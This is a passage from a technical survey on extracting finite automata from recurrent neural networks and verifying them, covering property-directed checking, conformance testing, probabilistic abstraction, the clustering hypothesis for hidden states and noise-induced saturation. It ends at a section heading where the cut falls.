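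They compared this property-directed method with two simpler ones on LSTMs trained on 30 random automata with up to 30 states and five letters. They checked 138 requirements with ε = 0.0005, 99.95 per cent confidence and a limit of ten minutes each.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of violating words | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random words only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
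| extract an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was much faster than the others, and its final automata had 26 states on average, against 319 for extraction without a requirement. But random testing found violations of 122 requirements, so the property-directed method must have missed at least 13. Sample size may be part of the reason. With these settings, the general inequality behind the random test allows up to 16.6 million words, whereas the first equivalence test of the property-directed method uses about 16,600.

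The choice of sampler also affects how many violations the property-directed method finds. A second comparison, with a limit of five minutes on a different computer, tested three samplers on the same networks and requirements. The method found 94 violations when it drew letters at random, 109 when it drew words with the help of the automaton H, and 30 when it searched for words on which the network's output was close to its threshold.

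H can also reveal whole families of errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the letters abce formed a loop in H. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all of these words. They counted such a loop as a faulty flow if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions gave an error, and found one for 81 of the 109 violations. The tests confirm 100 errors in this case but do not prove that the pattern continues beyond 100 repetitions.

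The same method can test robustness to changed symbols, which the interval-based verifiers handle badly. The words that differ from a given word in at most r positions form a regular language, as do the words reachable by up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, so an automaton for these neighbours can serve as the requirement. On words of about 50 to 500 letters from two simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average to certify a word, compared with 24.0 seconds for random changes. These certificates are statistical and allow a small share of harmful changes, whereas the proofs for pen strokes and images rule them out within the stated range.

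### Tests built from the automaton

Random words rarely reach the parts of an automaton that only a few specific inputs lead to. In the digits task, the shortest accepted word is 12345, and a random five-symbol word from the alphabet of 31 has a one in 28.6 million chance of being 12345. Conformance testing avoids this problem by using the proposed automaton to construct the test words. Each test begins with a word that leads to a chosen state, continues with a middle part that explores from there, and ends with a sequence that distinguishes the expected state from others. Tests that begin with 12345 therefore explore from a state that random words almost never reach.

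In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combine L* with tests of this kind. Their method needs only the network's outputs, so it works the same way for an Elman network, a GRU or an LSTM. L* uses each failed test as a counterexample, which needs no further check because it comes from running the network.

The systematic form of conformance testing gives a conditional guarantee, which dates from work in the 1970s on testing finite machines. If the network behaves like a finite automaton with at most k more states than the proposed one, and it passes every test with a middle part of up to k + 1 symbols, then the network and the proposed automaton are equivalent. For the two-state automaton above and k = 10, this requires at most 8,190 tests, because each test combines one of two starting words, one of 4,095 middle parts and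 the same ending.

The condition on k is the weak point, because nobody knows in advance how many states a network has. The network with weight 0.4 looks like a two-state machine but distinguishes about a hundred states in 32-bit arithmetic, because each 0 after a 1 puts it in a different state until it fails. The method would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tests to guarantee finding this error. Choosing the middle parts of the tests at random makes long middle parts practical but gives up the guarantee. A "verified" verdict then means only that the automaton satisfies the requirement and that the network passed the chosen tests.

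### Controllers that replace the network

Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu extract automata from recurrent policies, which are networks that choose an agent's next action based on everything it has observed so far. They pass the network's memory through a layer with discrete values, a technique that belongs with the discrete networks discussed later. The extracted automaton is a finite-state controller, which moves between a few memory states as observations arrive and chooses each action based on its current memory state.

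The method also requires a finite model of the environment that includes the probability of each outcome. The controller and the model together form a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker can calculate exactly how likely the chain is to reach a goal or enter a dangerous state. If the result is not good enough, the analysis shows the situations in which the controller fails, and the designer can give the controller more memory or train the network further on those situations.

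The calculation applies to the controller. It applies to the network only if both always choose the same actions, or choose them with the same probabilities, and nobody can confirm this from a finite number of runs. But the designer can use the controller in place of the network. The calculation then holds in practice if the model describes the real environment well enough.

### Probabilities over clusters

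L* needs a small alphabet because every state needs a row for each of its one-symbol extensions. It is therefore impractical for text, where each word in the vocabulary is a symbol. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using clusters of hidden states as the alphabet.

The method runs the network on its training data, collects the hidden states and sorts them into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Each training text then becomes a trace, which is the sequence of clusters the network passes through, followed by the text's label. The method arranges all traces in a tree and counts how many pass through each node. If 80 traces begin with cluster a and 50 of those continue with a, the probability of that step is 50/80, or 0.625. Nodes that end in the same cluster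 and have similar probabilities for what follows are then merged, which produces a probabilistic automaton. The method starts with K = 2 and adds one cluster at a time until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requires.

To predict the network's answer on a new text, the method runs the network to obtain the trace, then follows the trace through the automaton. For one positive film review, the automaton ended in a state from which the probability of the label "positive" was 0.846, so it predicted "positive".

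Dong and colleagues tested their method on GRUs and LSTMs that classify film reviews from two collections. The probabilistic automata extracted within 400 seconds agreed with the networks on 86 to 95 per cent of the test reviews. Weiss and colleagues' method timed out on both collections, one of which has a vocabulary of 20,995 words. On the artificial languages, its automata agreed with the networks slightly more often than the probabilistic automata did.

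These figures are difficult to compare with those for L*, because the probabilistic automaton reads the network's trace rather than the text. The last hidden state determines the network's answer, so the last cluster in the trace already reveals much about that answer. With two clusters (K = 2), the automata for GRUs had only five states: one for the start, one for each cluster and one for each label. Such an automaton records only the cluster of the latest hidden state. More clusters can preserve more of the history, but they may make the automaton hard to read. For one collection of reviews, it grew from 5 states with two clusters to 1,505 with ten.

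A model checker can calculate probabilities on the automaton, but these describe how the network's traces typically continue on data like the training set. They do not show which texts produce which traces, so a "verified" verdict cannot exclude a dangerous input. A suspicious trace is also harder to confirm than a suspicious word, because one must first find a text that produces it.

The automaton can still be useful as a warning system. Dong and colleagues used it to detect reviews that another program had slightly altered to make the network misclassify them. It usually gave the network's label a less decisive probability for these reviews than for unaltered ones. When altered and unaltered reviews were paired at random, with eight or ten clusters, the altered one was rated more suspicious in about 85 per cent of pairs from one collection and 92 to 93 per cent from the other.

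### Inputs that are real numbers

All these methods except the one based on clusters need a finite alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata from networks that read real numbers. The automata have transitions labelled with intervals, so one transition might apply to every input between 1.4 and 3.39. The user first divides the possible inputs into a few classes, such as positive and negative numbers, and no interval may span two classes.

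The method records the inputs, hidden states and outputs from a set of runs and arranges them in a tree. When several runs share a transition, it widens that transition's interval to include all their inputs. It then merges states that have the same output and similar hidden states, much as Merrill and Tsilivis do for ordinary automata. Neither widening nor merging removes a path, so the final automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted.

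Slimi and colleagues call the result an over-approximation, but it over-approximates only the recorded runs, not the network. If the automaton contains no violation, neither do those runs, but one could also establish this by inspecting them directly.

Recorded runs can miss many of the sequences that a network accepts. Slimi and colleagues adapted the Tomita languages by replacing one symbol with numbers between 0 and 10 and the other with numbers between −10 and 0. They recorded 1,000 sequences of at most 20 numbers for each language. The automata agreed with the networks on 63 to 99 per cent of the test sequences, depending on the language. In 37 per cent of the tests for the second language, the automaton rejected a sequence that the network accepted, and any of these sequences could be a violation that the check misses. The opposite error, accepting a sequence that the network rejects,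 causes only false alarms. Its rate was at most 0.5 per cent for every language except the fourth, where it was 7.7 per cent. Recording more runs would probably reduce the number of missed sequences.

Slimi and colleagues merge states with similar hidden vectors, and Dong and colleagues group hidden vectors by distance, a practice Kolen criticised. How well such automata describe a network therefore depends on whether nearby hidden states also mean the same thing for its task.

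## Do the hidden states of ordinary trained networks form clusters?

The clustering hypothesis is that the hidden states a trained network visits form groups whose members have the same meaning for its task. Researchers have relied on this idea since about 1990, and Slimi and colleagues still did in 2025. Muškardin and colleagues, who named the hypothesis, illustrate it with two film reviews, one of which calls a film great and the other awesome. A network that classifies reviews should pass through the same clusters on both, because the reviews mean nearly the same thing.

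For a regular language, two hidden states mean the same if the words that lead to them take the smallest automaton for the language to the same state. Most tests of the hypothesis use regular languages because this definition is exact and researchers know the right answer.

The hypothesis combines three claims that can hold or fail separately. Hidden states are linearly separable if flat boundaries can divide them by automaton state. They form clusters if they gather in groups with empty space between them, whether or not the groups correspond to automaton states. The clusters match the automaton if no cluster contains hidden states that belong to different automaton states. Testing separability requires the correct automaton, which supplies a label for every hidden state. An engineer with an unfamiliar network has no labels, so a clustering algorithm has to find the groups from distances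 alone. This works only if there are gaps between groups and those gaps separate hidden states that belong to different automaton states.

### Separable without a gap

A variant of the one-unit network shows how far apart these claims can be:

h(t) = tanh(0.9h(t−1) + 6x(t)),  h(0) = −1.

In exact arithmetic, this network accepts a word if and only if it contains a 1, for the same reason as the network with weight 0.4 from an earlier section. The boundary at h = 0 therefore separates the two automaton states. Each 0 still moves h closer to that boundary, but more slowly than with weight 0.4.

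| Number of 0s | h if the word has only these 0s | h if a 1 comes before them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | −0.7163 | 0.7163 |
| 5 | −0.3452 | 0.3452 |
| 15 | −0.1056 | 0.1056 |
| 50 | −0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | −0.000013 | 0.000013 |

After 100 zeros, the hidden states on both sides lie within 0.00003 of the boundary, so a disturbance of that size can change the answer. No gap of any fixed width separates the two groups.

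A sample of short words would not show this. On words of at most 15 symbols, no hidden state falls between −0.106 and 0.118, so there seems to be a gap of about 0.22. A clustering algorithm would still not find the right groups, because there is a wider gap, of 0.28, between −1 and −0.716, which both belong to the rejecting state. A method that joined all hidden states less than 0.25 apart would form three clusters, one with only the starting state, one with only the values near 1, and one with everything in between, both accepting and rejecting.

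### Early evidence from small languages

Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017), in *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much tidier hidden states. They trained Elman networks on a few regular languages and grouped the hidden states with k-means, using the smallest number of clusters for which the resulting automaton agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of validation words. For the binary words that end in 100, the hidden states fell into five clusters, only one of which was accepting. In all their experiments, hidden states in the same cluster moved to the same cluster when the network read the same symbol.

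Some hidden states repeated exactly, so the network cycled before anyone grouped the states. Cohen and colleagues call this surprising, since two random vectors of real numbers almost never coincide, and suggest it may be evidence of generalisation. Rounding probably explains part of it. In the one-unit network with weight 3, for example, h settles near 0.9949 during a run of 0s after a 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic it stops changing after about five steps. Exact repetition is still good evidence of an attractor. The network with weight 0.9 has an attractor only at the boundary itself.

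The clusters were less reliable on a language modelled on English sentence structure. The extracted automaton classified 99.6 per cent of the words correctly but accepted the sequence "The the boy stands".

According to Muškardin and colleagues, Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth had already observed in 1993 that clusters become unstable when the hidden states come from longer sequences. The network with weight 0.9 would behave this way.

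### Reading automaton states from hidden states

Michalenko and colleagues tested separability on a larger scale, with about 500 randomly generated regular languages whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained one network on 1,000 words, half of them in the language. They then trained decoders to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state.

Linear and nonlinear decoders showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Michalenko and colleagues describe the accuracy as "in general not very high", and it fell as the automata grew. Even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training data perfectly, so the linear decoders' flat boundaries cannot explain the weak results. Some hidden states that belong to different automaton states must lie too close together for a flexible decoder to distinguish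 them.

Their explanation is that networks treat some automaton states as one. To find these states, they used a greedy procedure that repeatedly merges the two states whose merger raises decoding accuracy most. Merging always makes decoding easier, and with one state left the accuracy is 100 per cent, so they compared their procedure with merging states at random. Their procedure gave clearly higher accuracy, and a few mergers were usually enough to reach 90 per cent.

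The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, the first states to merge were those that read a run of the letters a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, states for the same position in the word tended to merge.

This makes the network's memory easier to interpret but is a problem for verification. For any two states of the smallest automaton, there is an ending that it accepts from one state and rejects from the other. If the network's hidden states for the two coincide, it gives the same answer after that ending in both cases, and one of the answers must be wrong. So either the hidden states differ slightly in a way the decoders miss, or the network makes errors that its tests did not reveal. With 1,000 training words, undetected errors are quite plausible, but decoding accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is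 correct.

### A larger test

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues trained networks on 59 regular languages to find out whether clustering works without the labels that decoders use. Muškardin and colleagues added 15 context-free languages in the 2024 version.

Five of the regular languages came from the literature, including Tomita's third, fifth and seventh. The rest came from 30 random DFAs with 5 or 10 states and 24 random Moore machines with 8 or 12. For each language, they trained Elman networks with tanh, Elman networks with ReLU, LSTMs and GRUs. Each architecture came in three sizes, with one layer of t units, one layer of 1.5t units, or two layers of t units each, where t is the number of transitions in the language's smallest automaton. They trained every combination twice, which makes 24 networks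 per language and 1,416 in all.

The training data for each language was 50,000 random words of 1 to 15 symbols. Training continued until a network classified all validation words correctly in three consecutive passes through the data, because earlier work suggested that this helps clusters form. The analysis excludes 66 networks whose accuracy in a separate test was below 80 per cent, which leaves 1,350. Another 600 networks for the context-free languages bring the total to 1,950.

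Muškardin and colleagues ran each network and the correct automaton side by side on 2,000 validation words and labeled each hidden state with the automaton state that accompanied it. This gave about 10,000 different hidden vectors per network. They then used two linear classifiers, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and logistic regression, to separate the vectors using the labels, and four clustering algorithms to group them without the labels. In the table, n is the number of states in the smallest automaton.

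| Algorithm | How it forms clusters | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres | k = n−1, n, n+1, 2n, 4n, 6n, 8n |
| DBSCAN | joins vectors in crowded neighbourhoods of radius ε | ε = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| OPTICS | works like DBSCAN but depends less on one radius | standard settings |
| mean shift | moves towards peaks in density, looking only within a window | window α, α/2, α/4, α/8 |

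The software estimates the window α from the data. Because OPTICS and mean shift are slow, they received only a quarter of the vectors.

### The ambiguity score

The study measures how far a cluster mixes automaton states with a score based on entropy. If a share p(q) of the vectors in a cluster belongs to automaton state q, the ambiguity of the cluster is

−Σ p(q) log p(q),

where the sum runs over all automaton states in the cluster and the logarithm has the number of automaton states as its base. The score is 0 if all vectors in the cluster belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states.

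Take an automaton with two states and a cluster with 90 vectors from one and 10 from the other. Its ambiguity is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47.

This score is high for a cluster in which nine out of ten vectors agree, because entropy rises steeply with the first few exceptions. The score also depends on the base. If the automaton has ten states, the same cluster scores only 0.14, so two languages can have equal scores but different numbers of errors.

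The score for a clustering is the average of its clusters' scores, and a weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its size. If a clustering consists of the cluster above and a pure one with 900 vectors, the plain average is 0.23 and the weighted average is 0.047. Both are 0 only if every cluster is pure, which Muškardin and colleagues call a perfect clustering.

A perfect clustering may have several clusters for one automaton state. Muškardin and colleagues chose ambiguity over the more common normalised mutual information because the latter can give a small clustering with errors a higher score than a perfect one with a few extra clusters. Such errors are worse than extra clusters, which only add redundant states, because a cluster that mixes automaton states loses a distinction that may determine whether the network should accept.

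### Results for regular languages

The next table gives results for selected methods on the 1,350 networks.

| Method | Average number of clusters | Average weighted ambiguity | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 8 | 0.004 | 1,235 |
| LDA | 8 | 0.009 | 1,003 |
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 0.395 | 49 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 0.200 | 209 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 0.068 | 432 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 0.018 | 783 |
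| DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 | 200 | 0.179 | 368 |
| DBSCAN, ε = 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 639 |
| OPTICS | 156 | 0.134 | 16 |
| mean shift, window α/4 | 136 | 0.011 | 1,296 |
| mean shift, window α/8 | 391 | 0.005 | 1,331 |

Logistic regression perfectly separated the sampled hidden states with flat boundaries for 91 per cent of the networks. Chance can't explain this, because flat boundaries can almost never separate 10,000 randomly labelled random points in the few hundred dimensions, at most, that these networks had. LDA failed on at least 232 of the networks that logistic regression separated, so flat boundaries can exist even when one linear method fails to find them.

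These results differ sharply from those of Michalenko and colleagues' decoders, most likely because the networks were trained differently. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 words per language, while the later networks were trained on 50,000 and had to classify all the validation words correctly, which leaves less room for treating two automaton states as one.

Clusters rarely correspond to automaton states one to one. K-means was perfect for only 49 networks with exactly n clusters, but for 783 (58 per cent) with 8n. A trained network seems to use several groups of hidden states for one automaton state. This is to be expected, because the latest symbol enters the hidden state directly and affects it even when it makes no difference to the automaton's state. In the one-unit network with weight 3, h is about 0.995 after a 1 and a 0 but 0.99999997 after two 1s. With up to six symbols in an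 alphabet, this effect alone could produce up to 6n groups.

With n−1 clusters, a setting not shown in the table, k-means was reportedly perfect for 42 networks. This is odd because n−1 pure clusters can contain at most n−1 different automaton states. Either the samples for those networks missed at least one state or the count is wrong. If the samples missed states, the test was easier for these networks than it should have been.

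DBSCAN's results depend on the averaging method. With ε = 0.5, its clusters had an average ambiguity of 0.002 but a weighted average of 0.179. Most of the clusters must therefore have been small and pure, while much of the ambiguity came from large mixed ones. One of the mixed clusters is probably the set of points that DBSCAN assigned to no cluster, since the software gives them all the same label.

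GRUs gave the clearest clusters with every method, and ReLU networks had the highest ambiguity on average, even with logistic regression. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh networks may form clusters near the extreme values of tanh, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. Among the 278 GRUs whose hidden states both linear methods separated perfectly, k-means with 8n clusters never had an ambiguity above 0.034. Over all architectures, the worst weighted ambiguity for k-means with 8n clusters was 0.67.

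### Why the best score is partly trivial

Mean shift with the narrowest window was perfect for 1,331 networks, more than logistic regression, which used labels. It was also the only clustering method to pass a stricter statistical test of whether weighted ambiguity is below 0.05 for at least 95 per cent of networks.

But a method that puts every vector in its own cluster always has an ambiguity of 0. Mean shift came close to this for some networks, finding more than 1,400 clusters among roughly 2,500 vectors. For a quarter of the networks, it found about 500 or more. Such clusters hardly group anything, and an automaton with 500 states in place of one with eight would be a poor abstraction. Muškardin and colleagues point this out and say it weakens their support for the hypothesis.

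The result for the window α/4 is harder to dismiss. The clustering was perfect for 96 per cent of the networks, with an average of 136 clusters of about 18 vectors each. This is twice as many clusters as k-means used with k = 8n, but far fewer than the number of vectors. The smaller sample helped, since fewer vectors give fewer chances for a mixed cluster. Still, the result suggests that hidden states very close to each other usually belong to the same automaton state in these networks, even where larger groups contain more than one.

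Someone analysing an unfamiliar network cannot take full advantage of this. Setting k = 8n requires knowing n, and computing the ambiguity score requires the correct automaton, but someone who had that automaton would not need to extract one. They have to choose the number of clusters by checking how often the extracted automaton agrees with the network, as Cohen and colleagues did. Agreement on a sample does not show that the clusters are pure.

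For some networks with perfect clusterings, Muškardin and colleagues built an automaton with one state per cluster. Each automaton was larger than the smallest one for its language, but removing redundant states gave the correct result, which confirms that the extra clusters did no harm in these cases. This does not prove anything about the network as a whole, because a perfect clustering score covers only the sampled hidden states.

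### Results for context-free languages

The 15 context-free languages come from earlier work on extracting grammars. They include nested brackets, words with equal numbers of two symbols in a row, and variations on both. A deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise each of them. All 600 networks reached more than 80 per cent accuracy.

The hidden states of these networks are harder to label. The full state of a pushdown automaton consists of its location, one of finitely many, and the contents of its stack. If the label included the whole stack, almost every hidden vector might get its own label, which would make the test easy to pass but the abstraction useless. Muškardin and colleagues therefore tried three shorter labels, and gave k-means more clusters when the label included stack information.

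| Label | Perfect with logistic regression | Perfect with k-means, k = 8n | Average weighted ambiguity of k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| location only | 43 of 600 | 10 of 600 | 0.245 |
| location and stack length | 30 of 600 | 16 of 600 | 0.234 |
| location and top symbol | 35 of 600 | 16 of 600 | 0.241 |

The ambiguity is about thirteen times the 0.018 that k-means achieved on regular languages. Even tiny clusters often contained states with different labels. With the narrowest window, mean shift found about 1,120 clusters per network, but when the label was location and stack length, the clustering was perfect for only 81 networks.

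Infinitely many bracket depths cannot all keep a fixed distance from each other in a bounded space, so some difficulty is expected in theory. This only partly explains the results, because a sample of short words contains only a few depths, which a network could in principle keep well apart. Most of these networks apparently did not, although they classified most words correctly.

Muškardin and colleagues write that the result "can be considered a falsification" of the hypothesis for languages above the regular ones. That seems right if the hypothesis means that clusters match the natural states of a pushdown automaton. But the clusters may still mean something, because a network may have learned a regular language that resembles the context-free one on short words. The right labels would then be the states of that language's automaton, which nobody tested. The comparison with regular languages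 is also imperfect, because these networks had 3t or 5t units instead of t or 1.5t. Neither point seems enough to explain the fall in perfect clusterings from 58 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

### Accuracy and ambiguity

On regular languages, more accurate networks had clearer clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and weighted ambiguity. On context-free languages the correlation was −0.01, so a network's accuracy did not indicate whether its clusters were pure.

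Muškardin and colleagues also followed networks from the start of training and found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. If a network remained accurate on longer words, of 100 to 200 symbols, its ambiguity also remained constant. This is encouraging, because hidden states that drifted towards a boundary, as in the network with weight 0.9, would eventually mix.

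Part of the correlation arises because the score compares clusters with the automaton for the task, not with what the network does. Suppose a network has learned a slightly wrong automaton, which treats two states of the correct one as the same, and represents it with perfectly separate clusters. The hidden states for those two states share a cluster, so the ambiguity is high. This network would be ideal for verification, because an automaton extracted from its clusters would contain its error. A high score can therefore mean that a network has no clear clusters or that it has clear clusters for the wrong language.

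The correlation for regular languages also seems to include the 66 networks with low accuracy. If so, it covers a wider range of accuracies than the one for context-free languages, and a wider range tends to produce a stronger correlation. This may explain some of the difference, though a correlation of −0.01 is weak in any case.

### How far the results reach

Muškardin and colleagues name two main limitations. They looked for trends in a large set of results but ran statistical tests on only a few of them, and all their conclusions depend on the ambiguity score. They used small networks because clustering gets harder in spaces with many dimensions. They did not vary the optimiser or study what happens if training continues long after a network has become accurate. In a smaller experiment, they started from networks built to imitate automata, which the next section discusses.

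Muškardin and colleagues' results have little direct bearing on natural language, for which no correct automaton exists. They conjecture that clusters are even more ambiguous there. This is reasonable, and it matters for methods such as that of Dong and colleagues, which clusters the hidden states of networks that process film reviews. Such a method can still be useful if its automaton predicts the network's behaviour well, but good predictions do not show that the network treats all the reviews in a cluster as equivalent. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the clustering hypothesis alone when analysing a recurrent network. They were less cautious in 2023, when they had tested only regular languages and named safety-critical uses as the main exception.

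### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment since. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) instead offer an account of why clusters form. They trained a network of 100 ReLU units to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, a task that needs only two automaton states. They trained it on all sequences of up to 10 symbols, and it also worked on sequences of up to 10,000.

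They extracted an automaton after every pass through the data, treating two sequences as the same state if they led to the same hidden vector. At first the automaton grew into a tree in which each training sequence had its own state. Such a tree fits the training data but doesn't cover longer sequences. Once the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. When their number became finite, the network became accurate at every length they tested.

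The explanation uses the fact that small changes in a hidden state cause small changes in the output. Suppose two sequences should give the same output and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the hidden state of the other towards it then reduces the error. If this holds for all continuations in the training data, training can pull the two hidden states together until they coincide. In the simplified model of van Rossem and Saxe, two states merge if all their continuations have the same correct outputs and

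C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Here N is the number of shared continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies distances between hidden states. It reflects the size of the initial weights and is below 1. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore requires enough data, small initial weights and long enough sequences.

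The experiment agreed with the first requirement, since all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged had the same possible future outputs. The model also predicts that very short sequences may keep separate states, which fits the finding that trained networks use more groups than the smallest automaton has states. Its main limitation is that it describes only how two nearby hidden states affect each other during training. A single task with two automaton states is also a narrow test. This network used ReLU, the activation function with the least clear clusters in the larger study, so the choice of activation function does not prevent clusters if the data and the initial weights are right.

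Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) report in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* that networks trained only to accept or reject strings do not develop well-separated hidden states on difficult real-world data, although this training works on simple artificial languages. They extract machines that turn one string into another, for example a verb into its third-person form or a written word into its pronunciation.

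They also chose Elman networks over GRUs and LSTMs, partly because earlier work had found automata harder to extract from networks with gates. This seems to conflict with the finding that GRUs form the clearest clusters, though the disagreement may reflect different tasks and extraction methods. Another of their reasons is that memory cells retain information about all earlier states, so the next hidden state doesn't depend on the current one alone. That argument doesn't apply to a GRU, whose hidden state is its entire memory, or to an LSTM if the cell state is counted as part of its state.

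To get usable clusters, Ginn and colleagues changed what the network learns to predict and added a penalty that favours stable hidden states. Some clusters still contained hidden states that moved to different clusters after reading the same symbol. Their method has to split these clusters or discard the rarer transitions.

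## Training that pushes hidden states into clusters

When ordinary training doesn't produce clear clusters, one remedy is to change the training so that it pushes hidden states into them. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Zeng and Smyth proposed this in 1993. Muškardin and colleagues ended their 2023 study by planning to do the same, and they expected it to lead to explainability by design.

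The methods in this section keep the ordinary architecture and change the noise, the length of training, the starting weights or the penalties. On regular languages, accurate networks tend to have clearer clusters even without these methods. Clear clusters are therefore evidence that a method works only if they are clearer than those of ordinary networks with the same accuracy.

### Why saturation keeps a group together

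A tanh unit is saturated when its weighted sum is so far from zero that its output is close to 1 or −1 and barely reacts to small changes in the sum. The one-unit network with weight 3 is saturated in both groups, Low and High. Each step multiplies a small error in h by about 3(1 − h²), where 1 − h² is the slope of tanh at the new value. In both groups, h is at least 0.99 away from zero, so this factor is at most 0.06 and the error shrinks by at least 94 per cent at every step.

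Suppose h has settled at 0.9949 during a run of 0s and a disturbance lowers it by 0.1. The error shrinks to 0.0042 after the next 0, 0.00013 after the second and 0.000004 after the third. If every step instead adds an error of at most η, the total error never exceeds η(1 + 0.06 + 0.06² + …), or about 1.07η, as long as h stays in its group.

A network needs to shrink disturbances while keeping accepting and rejecting hidden states apart. In the network with weight 0.9, the factor never exceeds 0.9, so every disturbance shrinks, but so does the distance between accepting and rejecting states. In the network with weight 3, the factor is above 1 wherever the new h lies between −0.82 and 0.82, so hidden states near the boundary move apart while those inside each group move closer together.

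With many tanh units, the factor is at most the largest value of 1 − h² among the units, multiplied by the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix U, which is the most U can stretch any vector. If every unit has an absolute value of at least 0.99, disturbances shrink as long as the spectral norm is below 50. Training can therefore make hidden states more stable by saturating the units or by keeping the spectral norm small.

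### Noise in the activation function

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, saturate the units by adding noise inside tanh:

h(t) = tanh(U h(t−1) + V x(t) + b + h(t−1) ⊙ X).

Here X is a vector of random numbers, in most experiments with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. When a unit's weighted sum is near zero, tanh is steep and the noise passes almost unchanged into the hidden state. When the unit is saturated, tanh is flat and little of the noise gets through. Training can therefore move units into saturation to reduce the errors that noise causes.

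For the one-unit network, this noise is equivalent to randomly changing the recurrent weight, since 3h + hX = (3 + X)h. Reading a 0 changes the sign of h whenever X is below −3, which happens about once in 740 steps. With a recurrent weight of 0.9 it would happen in 18 per cent of steps, and with a weight of 6 about once in a billion. Because a larger weight makes these sign changes rarer, training tends to increase it, even if the network already classifies every training word correctly without noise.

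Oliva and Lago-Fernández multiply the noise by the old hidden state because they also use L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight. This penalty moves unneeded units towards 0, and ordinary noise would push them away from 0 again. A unit at 0 receives no noise under their formula, so it can stay at 0.

Networks of 20 units were trained on nine regular languages: Tomita's seven, the strings with an even number of a's, and the strings that start with b and end with a. Networks were also trained to add numbers digit by digit in base 2 and base 4. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on training and validation data, usually within 500 passes through the data. In some tests, starting without noise and gradually increasing it helped.

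In the resulting network for Tomita's third language, only 4 of the 20 hidden units were active. Their values were always close to 1 or −1 and formed 8 compact clusters. In the samples tested, each symbol took all members of a cluster to a single cluster. Removing redundant states from the automaton built from these clusters gave the smallest automaton for the language, which has 5 states. The network for base 4 addition had 6 active units and 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the recurrent layer, and it presumably stored the carry, the only information addition needs from earlier digits.

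### A million symbols and a push

Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested 20 networks per task on 100 strings of a million symbols each, although no training string was longer than 100 symbols. The noisy networks stayed at 100 per cent accuracy throughout on both languages for which they show results. Standard LSTMs began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a.

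The test is not very varied despite its length. If the symbols are random, almost every string breaks the rule of Tomita's third language within its first hundred symbols. After that the correct answer is always "reject", so the network only has to stay in the dead state. The other language is a better test of stability because the network must remember the first symbol for a million steps, but it still tests only one stored fact.

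In another experiment, they placed a network in one of its clusters, added random noise to the hidden state and let it read a few symbols. The hidden states returned to the centres of the correct clusters within a few steps, even when the noise had pushed some units outside the range from −1 to 1. For two tasks, they measured the average distance from the cluster centres after noise of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, starting from every cluster and using every input string of five symbols. The average fell almost to zero in all cases, although this does not rule out rare failures.

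There is fairly good evidence that noise causes the saturation. Oliva and Lago-Fernández show that a typical unit in a network trained without noise takes values across the whole range from −1 to 1, while one in a network trained with noise takes values only at the two ends. The mechanism also predicts this difference. The evidence that noise causes the stability on long strings is weaker, because the comparison is with an LSTM rather than the same Elman network trained without noise. Some clusters would probably have formed without noise, since Cohen and colleagues found consistent clusters in ordinary tanh networks on small regular languages.

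Networks trained with noise could still reach perfect accuracy on every task, but Oliva and Lago-Fernández do not compare training times with and without it. All the tasks need only small automata, so the results provide little evidence of how much noise would reduce accuracy on harder ones.

These networks look well suited to proof. The network for Tomita's third language has 8 clusters and 3 symbols, counting the marker that separates strings, so it has 24 transitions to check. A verifier could draw a small box around each cluster and check each transition in the same way as the four transitions of the one-unit network. The network for base 4 addition would need 238 such checks. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested samples from the clusters, which gives evidence that the network follows the automaton but does not prove it.

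### Training after the last error

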